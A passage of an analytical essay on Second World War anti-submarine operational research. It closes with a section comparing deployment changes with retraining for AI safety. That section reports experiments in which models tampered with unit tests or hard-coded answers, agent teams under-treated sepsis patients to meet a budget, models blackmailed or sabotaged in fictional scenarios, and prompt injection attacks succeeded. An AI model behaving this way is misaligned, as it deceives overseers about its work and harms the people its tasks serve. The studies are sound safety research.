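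Luck is an unlikely explanation for the score, because a given player would win all five games against an equal opponent only about 3% of the time. But Okell had months of practice, and Horton was new to the game. Roberts was also the umpire, and he wanted to persuade his new commander to adopt a tactic. Carlson says that Horton's 1954 biography gives a different account of the games, and concludes from this that Roberts cheated. Two conflicting accounts are weak evidence for such a serious charge, but they are a good reason not to rely on the score.

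Even five fair wins would show only that a practised player could beat an experienced submariner under Roberts's rules. To learn whether Beta was better than Alpha, Okell would have had to play some games with each. Horton's visit gave the unit a useful opponent, one who could choose his own way of escaping instead of following the staff's idea of a U-boat captain, although his experience came from British submarines in an earlier war.

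### Stepping aside from a torpedo

Roberts also claimed credit for Step Aside, the escorts' countermeasure to the Zaunkönig, a homing torpedo that German crews first used in September 1943. An escort that sighted a U-boat steered straight for it for two minutes to tempt it into firing. The escort then turned 60 degrees to one side for three minutes before heading for the boat again. At 17 knots it travelled about 1,700 yards on the new course, which took it nearly 1,500 yards to the side of its old one. The British thought the torpedo could detect a ship only within about 300 yards. Once the U-boat had dived, the escort went to where it had dived and slowed to search with Asdic.

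Roberts said his unit designed the manoeuvre and sent it out in less than a day. According to Carlson, civilian engineers in another department developed it, and Western Approaches Command issued the first draft on 27 September, after the battle in which the torpedo first appeared.

Step Aside may also have worked because it slowed the ship, rather than for the reason its designers had in mind. They assumed the torpedo listened in a single beam straight ahead, but it had two beams, angled 30 degrees to either side, so a ship that turned away could move into one of them. Carlson thinks slowing to 7 or 8 knots was what mattered. The Germans had designed the torpedo to follow ships making 10 to 18 knots, whose propellers made much more noise. Walker apparently preferred to point his ship at the U-boat and slow to 7 knots without turning aside.

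Roberts claimed that homing torpedoes hit no further escorts that carried out Step Aside properly. These torpedoes had hit nearly two dozen escorts by the end of the war, but this does not quite disprove his claim, because he could say that any ship that was hit had not carried out the manoeuvre properly. A fair test would count every use of the manoeuvre, including those in which the escort was hit. Many ships also began towing noisemakers within weeks, which makes the effect of Step Aside even harder to measure.

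### What a game can add to the records

An escort captain's report described a battle from only one side. On the game floor, the staff could replay it from the U-boat's position, ask what its captain would do next and try another response within minutes. This made it easy to come up with ideas. Roberts's question about Annavore was a good one, even if his answer was only partly right.

Replaying a war game does not reveal errors in the figures its designers put into it. If the rules give every torpedo a range of two and a half miles, the staff can replay a battle fifty times without discovering that some torpedoes go farther. The same is true of assumptions about the enemy's behaviour. If U-boats had fired salvoes from a distance, as in the simulation by Lloyd and colleagues, officers who played a game built around a lone boat among the convoy's columns would have practised against the wrong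 attack.

Modern wargamers usually treat games as one step in a longer process. Bradbeer (2025), in *OA and Wargaming for Defence Procurement*, argues that a game is often more useful for informing another kind of analysis than as an analysis in itself. Mouat (2025), who uses WATU as an example, describes a cycle in which analysts use games to understand a problem, measure it with other games and calculations, follow this with a real-life test, and use training games to give people practice. The American trials against friendly submarines were real-life tests. Much of the testing of WATU's tactics took place in battle, where nobody could hold the other conditions constant.

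### Five thousand officers

WATU also taught a six-day course of lectures and games for up to 50 officers at a time. About 5,000 attended before the unit closed in July 1945, an average of nearly 30 a week. Most escort captains and their deputies were reservists or came from Commonwealth and Allied navies. They had no formal training in anti-submarine warfare and rarely had a chance to practise coordinated manoeuvres at sea.

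Carlson considers teaching the unit's real achievement. He thinks WATU mostly refined other people's tactics, such as Walker's Buttercup and a Canadian manoeuvre that became Pineapple, but that its staff were very good at breaking tactics down so that tired officers could learn them. The escort commander Peter Gretton, who married one of the unit's Wrens, said it "made a number of very stupid officers really THINK". Lloyd and colleagues judge WATU highly effective at creating tactics as well as teaching them. But they rely on books by Williams and Parkin and a 2017 paper by Paul Strong, and Carlson says that the academic work on the unit is based on those two books. His view of the tactics is better supported, because he compared Roberts's claims with the orders the navy issued.

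The best-known success credited to WATU is the defence of convoy ONS 5 in the spring of 1943. The Naval Review's *A Game of Birds and Wolves* says its escorts used the unit's tactics against 30 U-boats. By then escorts also had better radar and more help from aircraft. Before WATU existed, Walker's group had sunk four U-boats around convoy HG 76 for the loss of two merchant ships, a destroyer and an escort carrier, so a well-led group could do well without WATU.

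Nobody seems to have published a comparison of escort groups before and after the course, or of trained and untrained groups in the same months. Such a comparison might have been possible in 1942, when some officers had taken the course and others had not. It would have measured the effect of the teaching more than that of the tactics, since untrained officers could read the same manoeuvres in their convoy instructions. To measure the effect of the tactics, analysts would have had to compare attacks in which escorts used them with similar attacks in which they did not.

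There may also have been too few battles to show whether training reduced losses. Suppose convoys lost an average of four ships per wolf-pack attack with an untrained escort group and three with a trained one. Even if losses otherwise varied only by chance, analysts would need about 28 battles of each kind for that difference to be statistically convincing. The American study of wolf-pack attacks in 1941 and 1942 covered 42 battles in all.

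## New equipment or better use of old equipment in the Atlantic victory

Blackett believed that scientists had put too much effort into inventing devices and "too little in the proper use of what we have got". Baxter quotes the remark in his history of the airborne depth charge. The table compares changes in how equipment was used with the main new equipment of the campaign. Fisher, in *Numbers are Essential*, counted the escorts and long-range Liberator bombers that reached the North Atlantic in spring 1943. The figure for escort carriers comes from the Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a secret study by ASWORG's post-war successor.

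| Change | Measured effect | Time to take effect | Cost | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-foot depth setting | Success rate of air attacks roughly doubled in 1942 | About a year | A new firing pistol | Both |
| Wider stick spacing | Predicted rise in kills from 19% to 26% of attacks | Adopted March 1943 | Almost nothing | New use |
| White aircraft | 20–30% more U-boats caught on the surface, mostly a prediction | A few months | Paint | New use |
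| Planned flying | 61% more flying per aircraft in one squadron | Five-month trial | Observers and planners | New use |
| Larger convoys | Ships in the largest convoys about a third as likely to be lost as in the smallest | Several months | Slower deliveries | New use |
| Torpex explosive | About 50% more power; no separate measure of kills | Seven months from request to delivery | Explosive taken from bombs | New equipment |
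| Centimetre radar | Bay sweep rate up from 94 to 210 square miles an hour, February to May 1943 | About three months | New radar sets | New equipment |
| Liberators in mid-Atlantic | Two thirds fewer ships torpedoed on days with air cover | Two months to go from 18 to 35 | 17 long-range bombers | Both |
| More escorts | About 0.075 fewer ships sunk per U-boat for each escort added | Weeks, once ships were free | Arctic convoys suspended | Both |
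| Escort carriers | 15 U-boats sunk in summer 1943 | Three with Atlantic convoys by mid-April 1943 | Carriers, aircraft and escorts | Both |
| Ship-borne direction-finding | No separate measure | On British escorts from early 1942 | New sets and operators | New equipment |

The table does not rank the changes, because their effects are in different units. But we can roughly compare the changes that helped aircraft sink U-boats, because their effects multiply. Suppose the depth setting doubled sinkings per attack, white paint increased attacks by 25%, wider spacing increased sinkings by 37%, and every squadron increased its flying hours by 61%, as one squadron did. Together, these changes would multiply sinkings by 2 × 1.25 × 1.37 × 1.61, or about 5.5.

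If Torpex increased kills by 25%, the new radar multiplied sightings per hour by 2.2, as it did in the Bay, and the extra Liberators multiplied flying hours by 1.9, new equipment would have multiplied kills by about 5.2. Several of these figures are predictions, or come from one squadron or one stretch of sea, so the difference between 5.5 for better use and 5.2 for new equipment is not meaningful. The figures suggest that better use gained about as much as new equipment, rather than much more, for far less money and labour.

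### Why changes in use paid so well

Changes in use could spread faster than new equipment because an order could reach every ship or squadron at once, while factories delivered equipment gradually. The Admiralty raised the limit on convoy size without building a ship. The navy could at first fill only about 260 aircraft depth charges a month with Torpex, about as many as Coastal Command used, so Coastal Command could not build up a stock. A change in use lost this advantage when it needed a new part, as the 25-foot depth-charge setting did.

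The gains were also large because the old practices were far from the best ones. Officers had assumed that crews should aim for the average depth of a U-boat, that small convoys were safer and that a good squadron kept most of its aircraft ready to fly. These assumptions sounded sensible, but few people had checked them against results. The scientists would probably have found much less to correct in an organisation that had been testing its rules for years.

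Each correction also made other resources more productive. If crews make 100 attacks a month, raising the success rate from 3.5% to 7% adds 3.5 U-boat sinkings a month. If new aircraft and radar later let them make 300 attacks a month, the same correction adds 10.5.

### Why the gains ran out

Coastal Command could make each correction only once. After its depth charges were exploding near the depth of a surfaced U-boat, no further change of setting could double the kill rate. By the end of the war, more than 45% of attacks on visible U-boats succeeded, so even if every attack had succeeded, the number of kills would have little more than doubled.

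Better use of old equipment also required a weapon that could seriously damage a submarine. In December 1939 a Coastal Command crew attacked the British submarine HMS Snapper by mistake. Their 100-pound anti-submarine bomb hit the base of her conning tower but broke only four light bulbs. The crew could hardly have aimed better, and no change of tactics would have made that bomb dangerous. McCue points out that when a measure of effectiveness multiplies several factors, a zero for any one of them makes the whole product zero.

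The Germans adapted as well. In January 1943, the Allies spread out their convoys, which had followed nearly the same routes for six months. In the first two weeks of the month, U-boats made only one contact with the convoys between North America and Britain. In his war diary, Dönitz called it "quite inexplicable" that the British had kept to the old routes for so long. But his codebreakers told him about the new southern route, and by 19 January he had a group of U-boats across it. About two weeks later, his boats sank 12 ships from convoy SC 118.

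New equipment also lost its advantage as the enemy learned to counter it. With the new radar, the sweep rate in the Bay of Biscay was highest in May 1943, but it was still slightly below the average for the previous summer, when crews had the old radar and U-boats had no search receivers. Admiral King wrote in 1945 that the side that countered quickly had "a decided advantage". McCue adds that even a device the enemy could defeat was useful until he had identified it and worked out a counter. Engineers could then try another wavelength, whereas the 100-foot depth-charge setting could be corrected only once.

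### How much Torpex contributed

Baxter argues for the importance of new equipment using the example of Torpex, a mixture of TNT, aluminium powder and the powerful explosive RDX. Philip Joubert, the head of Coastal Command, asked the Air Ministry for RDX in September 1941. The Ministry offered him a weaker explosive because it wanted the RDX for bombs.

The two sides disagreed about how much better Torpex was. Joubert had heard that it was 50% better for a given weight and 75% better for a given volume. Patrick Huskinson, who was in charge of developing the RAF's weapons, said the usual figure was 35% and warned that all the estimates came from a few small test explosions. Blackett, the scientist best known for preferring better use of old equipment to new devices, fought hard for the new explosive. He suspected that Huskinson was playing down Torpex, perhaps unconsciously, to protect the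 supply for the RAF's "big and beautiful bombs".

Torpex disappointed Joubert once it arrived. He had hoped that at least 20% of attacks would sink a U-boat, but in the summer of 1942 he put the rate at 6%. He thought the change in depth setting from 100 feet to 25 had probably helped at least as much as the explosive.

The American example of a stick of four charges allows a rough check of Torpex's effect. If the force of an explosion falls with the square of the distance, 50% more power extends the lethal radius by 22%. With the charges spaced slightly wider to match, the chance of sinking a visible or barely submerged U-boat rises from 24% to about 29%, or to about 31% with 75% more power. Torpex would therefore have increased kills by 20 to 30%. With charges set to explode at the old depth of 100 feet, the chance would have remained zero with either explosive.

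Later results also suggest that Torpex was only part of the explanation. Crews were using it throughout the second half of 1942, when 7% of their attacks sank a U-boat. Between July and October 1943 the rate was 30%, though that figure covers only attacks on visible boats. Crews were still using the same explosive, but they were aiming better, spacing their charges differently and attacking more boats that stayed on the surface to fight.

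Baxter quotes an armament expert who served in Iceland and believed that Coastal Command could never have begun to sink U-boats without Torpex. That seems too strong, since by the American calculation ordinary TNT had a reasonable chance at the right depth. John Slessor, Joubert's successor, called the Torpex charge the decisive weapon of his squadrons, provided that crews set its depth correctly, spaced the stick properly and aimed well.

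Joubert wanted to replace the 250-pound Torpex depth charge with a 600-pound bomb. He blamed the depth charge for misses that were mostly due to his crews' aim. Crews used the bomb in only 28 attacks during the war, compared with 1,170 for the depth charge, and it sank one U-boat in 1943.

### The Liberators that were somewhere else

The mid-ocean gap in air cover measured about 300 by 600 miles, according to Goette's *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"*. A convoy making 7 knots needed nearly two days to cross the shorter distance and three and a half for the longer. Very-long-range Liberators, American four-engined bombers, were the only land-based aircraft that could patrol there. On 15 March 1943 Coastal Command had 18 of them in Iceland and Northern Ireland.

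Blackett estimated that a Liberator escorting convoys from Iceland saved at least half a dozen merchant ships in a service life of about 30 sorties. He thought the same aircraft, if used to bomb Berlin, would drop less than 100 tons of bombs, kill perhaps two dozen people and destroy some houses. Per 100 sorties, his estimate equals at least 20 ships saved, which fits other wartime estimates of 30 for escorting threatened convoys and three for escorting any convoy, if most of the Liberator's flights went where U-boats were gathering.

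Advocates of bombing replied that protecting ships could not defeat Germany. Churchill had said in 1940 that "the Bombers alone provide the means of victory", and according to Goette the bombing strategy prevailed until the end of 1942. Blackett's comparison also left out some benefits of bombing, such as forcing Germany to keep guns and fighters at home to defend its cities.

Arthur Harris objected to giving up 190 bombers for the Bay, but his objection applied much less to the mid-Atlantic, which needed only a few aircraft. By mid-May 1943 there were 35 Liberators, up from 18 in March. If each flew 50 hours a month on 15-hour flights, 18 aircraft could make 60 flights a month and 35 could make 117. The American analysts had estimated that covering every threatened convoy would take 80 flights a month. Bad weather would have reduced the actual numbers, but the force seems to have grown from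 slightly too small to large enough.

The bombing of Germany was only one reason the mid-Atlantic gap lacked aircraft. Coastal Command had assigned two new squadrons of long-range Liberators to protect the convoys supplying the invasion of North Africa. Rivalries between services and nations also delayed the basing of Liberators in Newfoundland, on the western side of the gap, until the summer of 1943. The naval historian Christopher Bell gives Churchill some of the credit for the Liberators eventually reaching the gap, because he backed a solution that took no long-range aircraft away from the bombing of Germany.

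The Liberator was new equipment, but the delay in using it over the mid-Atlantic air gap was partly a mistake in allocation. Torpex was similar. RDX, one of its ingredients, already existed, but the Air Ministry was putting it into bombs. If "better use" includes sending existing weapons where they do the most good, it deserves much of the credit that histories give to new equipment.

### The case for numbers

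Fisher argues that the decisive change in spring 1943 was simply more ships and aircraft. Most British escorts had carried centimetre radar and direction-finding sets since early 1942. A direction-finder picked up the radio reports of the U-boat following a convoy, so an escort or aircraft could go after it. But in March 1943, by his count, two British escort groups with both devices lost nine ships from convoy SC 122 and 13 from HX 229. Equipment they already had in March could not by itself explain the victory in May.

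Two earlier battles support the same conclusion. In November 1942 six Canadian escorts without either device lost 15 of convoy SC 107's ships. The next month another six Canadian escorts, newly fitted with both, lost 14 from ONS 154 to a U-boat pack of about the same size. This is only one pair of battles, and the second group may not have had time to learn to use its equipment, but installing the devices did not immediately protect a convoy.

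Between March and May, the number of close escorts in the North Atlantic grew from about 75 to 95. The navy also created six support groups, each with about four ships at sea, to reinforce any convoy in danger. Three escort carriers joined them. Together these made 122 ships, an increase of 63%. Fisher puts the increase in fighting strength at 70 to 90%, perhaps because he gives more weight to carriers and destroyers.

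American records from 1941 and 1942 provide a separate estimate of what such an increase should have achieved. The average close escort grew only from 6.8 ships to 7.9. By the analysts' straight-line fit to these records, this would reduce losses from 0.69 ships per U-boat in the pack to 0.61. Adding a support group of four ships would reduce them to 0.31. Losses per U-boat would therefore fall by more than half, mostly because of the support groups.

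The May battles fit this prediction fairly well. Convoy ONS 5 lost 13 ships between late April and early May, most of them while it had about eight escorts. Support groups joined the battle, and seven U-boats were lost. In the other transatlantic convoy battles in May, U-boats sank six ships and lost 13 of their own. Max Horton, who commanded the escorts, had foreseen the change in a letter of 23 March. Until then, he wrote, he had lacked the means for "those very simple things for which numbers are essential".

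Radar still mattered. Fog settled over ONS 5 during the battle, so the U-boats' lookouts could see very little while the escorts' radar worked well. Without radar, the same number of ships would probably have sunk far fewer U-boats that night. Fisher also acknowledges that ten of the new Liberators had centimetre radar. His argument shows that radar and direction-finding were not enough on their own, but not that the extra ships would have won without them.

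The escort carriers' contribution is harder to judge. Their aircraft sank only three of the 60 U-boats destroyed in the North Atlantic between February and May 1943. Convoys ON 184 and HX 239 crossed with carriers and lost no ships, but SC 130, which had a support group and Liberators instead of a carrier, also lost none. The carriers did more that summer, when their groups hunted U-boats in mid-ocean and sank 15.

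Most of the April reinforcements were ships the navy had been using elsewhere. It suspended the Arctic convoys to Russia, which released 15 destroyers, and reduced the escorts for supplies to North Africa. Fisher concludes that the Allies could have won in autumn 1942 if they had sent their forces to the Atlantic sooner. As evidence, he notes that the British escort carriers on the African and Arctic routes sank no U-boats between September 1942 and April 1943. But these carriers were there to protect other ships, so counting sinkings is a poor way to judge them. His calculation also leaves out the weaker invasion force or reduced supplies to Russia that an earlier victory in the Atlantic might have meant.

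### What codebreaking was worth

During the war, most operational researchers did not know when decoded messages had guided a search, so they could credit equipment or tactics for a high rate of sightings that came from secret intelligence. After the war, the Operations Evaluation Group used captured German records and Allied intelligence files to measure the effect of codebreaking on both sides.

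The study followed 266 convoys between North America and Britain from July 1942 to March 1944, leaving out the summer of 1943, when U-boats stayed away. U-boats found 49% of the 98 convoys on which German codebreakers had useful information, and 26% of the others. After allowing for how many U-boats were at sea and how long each convoy took to cross, the analysts found that a decoded message raised the rate of contact to about 1.7 times normal, or two and a half times normal for convoys that Dönitz had specifically chosen to attack.

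Some of the largest effect may come from Dönitz's choice of which convoys to attack. He could pick those that were close to a pack or on which he had unusually good information, then move more boats into their path. The study estimated that the U-boats would have sunk about 100 fewer ships without decoded messages.

Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, repeated the calculation with a stricter definition. He counted only the 39 convoys for which Dönitz's war diary mentioned useful decoded messages. Against the rest, each U-boat in effect searched 1,900 square miles a day. An average of 6.6 convoys were at sea in an area of three million square miles, and U-boats spent 18,666 boat-days there:

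expected contacts = 1,900 × 6.6 × 18,666 ÷ 3,000,000 = 78

The U-boats actually made 91 contacts. Convoys that they found without decoded messages lost an average of 2.56 ships each, so the Allies would have lost about 199 ships in 78 contacts. They lost 263, or 64 more. The two estimates are therefore 24% and 38% of all the ships lost from these convoys. The stricter estimate is probably too low, because decoded messages that the diary did not mention had also exposed some of the convoys in Behrens's comparison group.

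In June 1943 the Allies changed their convoy cipher, which ended most of the advantage the Germans had gained from reading it. Changing it a year earlier might have saved more ships than many new weapons did. But the change came too late to explain the Allied victory in May.

Allied codebreaking is harder to evaluate. The Operations Evaluation Group looked at 37 cases between March 1943 and March 1944 in which a German patrol group was waiting for convoys. When the Allies decoded the group's position in time, it still found a convoy in 16 of 20 cases. When they decoded it too late or not at all, the group found a convoy in 15 of 17. This small difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also misses cases in which a warning delayed contact until the convoy was nearly safe, or sent other convoys around the danger.

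The evidence is better for the carrier hunts of summer 1943. The analysts treated a U-boat as exposed for up to five days after a message revealed its position. They then compared exposed boats with the others in the same part of the ocean:

| | Exposed by decoded messages | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| U-boat days at sea | 246 | 1,673 |
| Attacks | 9 | 35 |
| U-boats sunk | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of attack per day | 3.7% | 2.1% |
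| Chance of being sunk per day | 2.0% | 0.6% |

If decoded messages had made no difference, exposed boats would have suffered at least five of the 15 sinkings by chance about 3% of the time, and at least nine of the attacks about 10% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that codebreaking helped the hunters, though a few different results could change it a great deal. The analysts also chose the five-day limit partly because shorter periods contained hardly any attacks.

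Some of the boats sunk were tankers that refuelled other U-boats at sea. Decoded messages could have led hunters directly to five of the ten tankers sunk while on station. These sinkings may have been the most valuable results, given how much refuelling at sea mattered in McCue's model.

### What the data can separate

The most convincing estimates come from comparing similar operations in the same months. American crews used two depth settings during the same half-year, convoys had air cover on some days but not others, and German codebreakers exposed some convoys but not the rest. None of these was a controlled experiment, but each comparison separates the effect of one factor from most other changes at the time.

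There is very little basis for comparing the effects of the changes made in spring 1943. Support groups reinforced 20 of the 22 transatlantic convoys that sailed between 6 April and 19 May, leaving only two without them. In the same weeks, the extra Liberators and the carriers arrived, the Admiralty was allowing larger convoys, and Coastal Command was spacing its depth charges more widely. Fisher thinks Allied codebreaking had changed little since December 1942, but it had become faster. Of the German messages they decoded from March 1943, the Allies read about 12% within a day, compared with 44% for April.

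Records from the following winter show the stages of the campaign separately, but not the effects of individual causes. The average U-boat's ability to find convoys fell to 64% of its level in the second half of 1942, and the rate at which it sank their ships fell to 18%, so sinkings per contact must have fallen to about 28%. Better routing and codebreaking could account for much of the drop in contacts, while the larger drop in sinkings per contact points more to escorts, aircraft and weapons. Behrens warns against dividing the credit this neatly, because intelligence could also help the escorts after a U-boat had found the convoy.

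Lloyd and colleagues see the victory as the result of many gradual improvements in numbers, weapons, training and air cover, whereas Fisher emphasises the sudden reinforcement. Both could be right. Blackett described convoy battles as unstable, so that a small advantage could quickly become a large one. When U-boats sank two or three ships, escorts left their stations to counter-attack and rescue survivors, which let more U-boats through. A stronger escort could close the gaps before they got through. In the North Atlantic, U-boats sank eight ships for every boat lost in March 1943, and barely one for every two boats lost in May. If several improvements were needed to bring about this reversal, removing any one might have prevented the victory, and there would be no single correct way to divide the credit among them.

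## Experiments on AI models that change the deployment instead of retraining

A company whose AI model behaves unsafely can train the model further or change how people use it, a choice much like the one between new weapons and better use of old ones. Researchers can test changes in use far more cleanly than the wartime scientists could, because they can give one model the same task hundreds of times and alter a single thing about its surroundings.

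### Inside the model and around it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its replies depend on its parameters, usually billions of numbers, which developers set by training. They first adjust the parameters until the model is good at predicting an enormous amount of ordinary text. They then train it on examples of good replies, and usually also reward it for replies that score highly. A team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-related behaviour in its Gemini models seemed to come from the ordinary text and the example replies rather than the rewards. Retraining adjusts the parameters further, which in effect produces a different model.

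A deployment configuration is everything the developer or a customer puts around the model when using it. It includes standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the tools and files the model can use, the number of attempts it gets, any checks on its output, and whether it works alone or with other copies of itself. Two products can share a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

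The experiments give evidence on how much unsafe behaviour falls when only the configuration changes, and whether a newly trained model does better in the same setting.

### Programming tests that no honest answer can pass

Programmers check their code with unit tests, short programs that compare the code's output with the right answer. An AI model that writes code can cheat by tampering with the tests or by writing code that works only on them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this cheating by altering the tests in existing sets of programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. If a description implied an answer of 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. The researchers told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A model could then pass only by cheating, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

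On short problems, the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest were to stop if the model found a faulty test and explain the fault. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92% of problems with the loosest wording and 1% with the strictest. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly change how many ordinary problems the models solved.

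Stricter wording helped much less on larger tasks taken from real software projects. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66% to 54%, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 55% to 50%. A developer who tested the wording only on short problems would have greatly overestimated its effect.

The researchers then used the larger tasks to try changes in what the models could do:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
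|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell almost to zero | Models solved fewer |
| Let models read the tests but not alter them | Fell, especially for Opus 4.1 | Recovered most of that loss |
| Allow several attempts, with feedback | Rose from 33% to 38% on average | Solved 83% instead of 80% |
| Let models stop and ask for a person | Fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3 | Relatively small loss |

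Hiding the tests stopped models from cheating successfully, but they may still have tried. Protecting the tests worked well on Opus 4.1 because it cheated mostly by editing them, whereas the OpenAI models also cheated in other ways, such as creating objects that count as equal to anything. The option to stop had little effect on Opus 4.1. Some of its effect on the other models came from ending the run as soon as the model asked for help, which left no later attempts in which to cheat.

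### Somewhere to report the fault

Instead of artificially altered tests, Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used nine programming problems whose original tests were faulty. Most of the faults were that the tests rejected valid answers. Gomez tested eight models with a tool for reporting such faults, with a written policy against cheating, with both, and with neither. A run counted as cheating if the model hard-coded an answer or changed the test files. In each configuration, each model tried every problem five times, for a total of 360 runs.

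| Configuration | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| No additions | 23.6% |
| One added sentence against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% |

The effects of the tool and the policy roughly multiply, like the factors in an air attack on a U-boat. The tool alone left 64% of the cheating, and the policy alone left 41%. If they worked independently, together they would leave 26% of it, or cheating in 6.2% of runs, which is close to the 5.3% that Gomez measured.

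Models solved about as many problems with the combination (52.5%) as without it (50.6%), although the sample was too small to rule out a loss of up to about five percentage points. The cost per run did not measurably change. The reports that models filed were also useful, because 153 of the 154 named the actual fault in the checking program.

Six of the eight models stopped cheating when they had both the tool and the policy. The other two, both from Google's Gemini family, went from cheating in about 40% of their combined runs to 21%. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often when it had only the tool or only the policy, so a developer who tried only one of them on that model might have abandoned a good idea.

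The average reduction also overstates what a typical model would gain, because Gomez included only models that had cheated in at least 8% of runs without additions, which left out six others. She also told the models that reporting a fault was always better than gaming the tests, so some of the reduction credited to the tool may be due to that advice.

In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, Gomez offered a reporting channel to ten models in a fictional blackmail scenario. Harmful acts fell from 38.7% of runs to 1.2%.

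### One agent or nine

Developers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps with tools, and sometimes as teams of agents that divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed for treating only 14 patients. Since 28 had sepsis, a program that met the cost goal would miss at least half of them. Meeting the 95% goal required catching 27 cases,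 which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 a patient.

Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With a model called Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, but only about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that did well on one task did not necessarily do well on another. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

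In transcripts of the sepsis runs, agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely to try the finished program on real patient data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours seem to explain most of the gap, 84% of which disappeared when the researchers controlled for them statistically.

They then tried to close the gap without retraining anything. These are the average gains over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught:

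| Configuration | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety document | 15 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming a safety lead gave one agent the duty to check the whole program and the authority to change any part of it. The lead and the document together also worked best on the news task, though for one model they closed only part of the gap.

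Catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients and spending more, whereas painting aircraft white had cost almost nothing. The experiment shows that a safety lead can change which goal a team favours, but not that it lets a team do better on both.

### The same arrangement with opposite effects

Some changes that people make for other reasons also affect safety, such as splitting work among agents. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how often this happens. He put safety questions to six models directly and through three kinds of "scaffold", a program that calls a model several times and combines the results. The 60,112 scored answers covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

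Two of the scaffolds lowered the safety score by less than one point on average. The third, which breaks a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, or one extra bad answer in about 14. It often dropped the answer choices from multiple-choice questions, so the copies were answering open-ended questions instead.

The effects on individual models were much larger than the averages. On the sycophancy questions, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Coastal Command could order the 25-foot depth setting for every squadron because a surfaced U-boat was equally shallow whichever aircraft attacked it, but an AI developer who finds a good configuration for one model has to test it again on the next. Gringras also found that asking the same question in open-ended instead of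 multiple-choice form could change the score by 5 to 20 points, so some apparent gains in safety may come from how it was measured.

### Safeguards compared with a newer model

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to get a model that reads it to obey them. Anthropic has run similar tests of this attack on successive models, with and without safeguards, so these tests come closest to a direct comparison between changing the configuration and changing the model.

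VentureBeat reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the developer describes its tests of the model. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Given up to 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. The environment therefore affected the success rate more than the safeguards did in these tests.

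The safeguards figures match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, so they may rest on as few as 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards protected only three more scenarios. The attempts were also not independent, a problem familiar from search theory. If they had been, each with a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. Some scenarios were probably easy to breach while others resisted nearly every attempt, so the average success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

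Anthropic's next big model, Mythos Preview, did far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page of notes on the model's system card, reports that single attacks in the same computer tests succeeded 0.43% of the time, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. *Section 8* of those notes gives results for a web browser, where attackers breached 80% of test environments with Opus 4.6 but only one of 148 with Mythos Preview. With safeguards they breached none, but a difference of one environment is too small to show how much the safeguards added.

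Here the new model clearly improved results more than the safeguards did, but retraining for safety may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable model to date, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a trick.

### What retraining achieved

To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers have to start from one model and train it further. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested the model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did something harmful in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

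The researchers then trained the model on examples in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times as large, and also improved behaviour in a broader audit. Training directly on situations like the test had lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in other audits. A developer who used that method could have believed the problem was solved when the test could simply no longer detect it.

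Gomez's reporting channel and this training addressed similar scenarios. The channel cut harmful acts to about a thirtieth of their former rate. The better training examples cut them to about a seventh, or roughly a twentieth when the researchers used more examples. The models and scenarios differed too much to say which method was better, but either could remove most of a known problem. Unknown problems are harder to remove. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents in other simulated workplaces that altered records or hid a change to a program.

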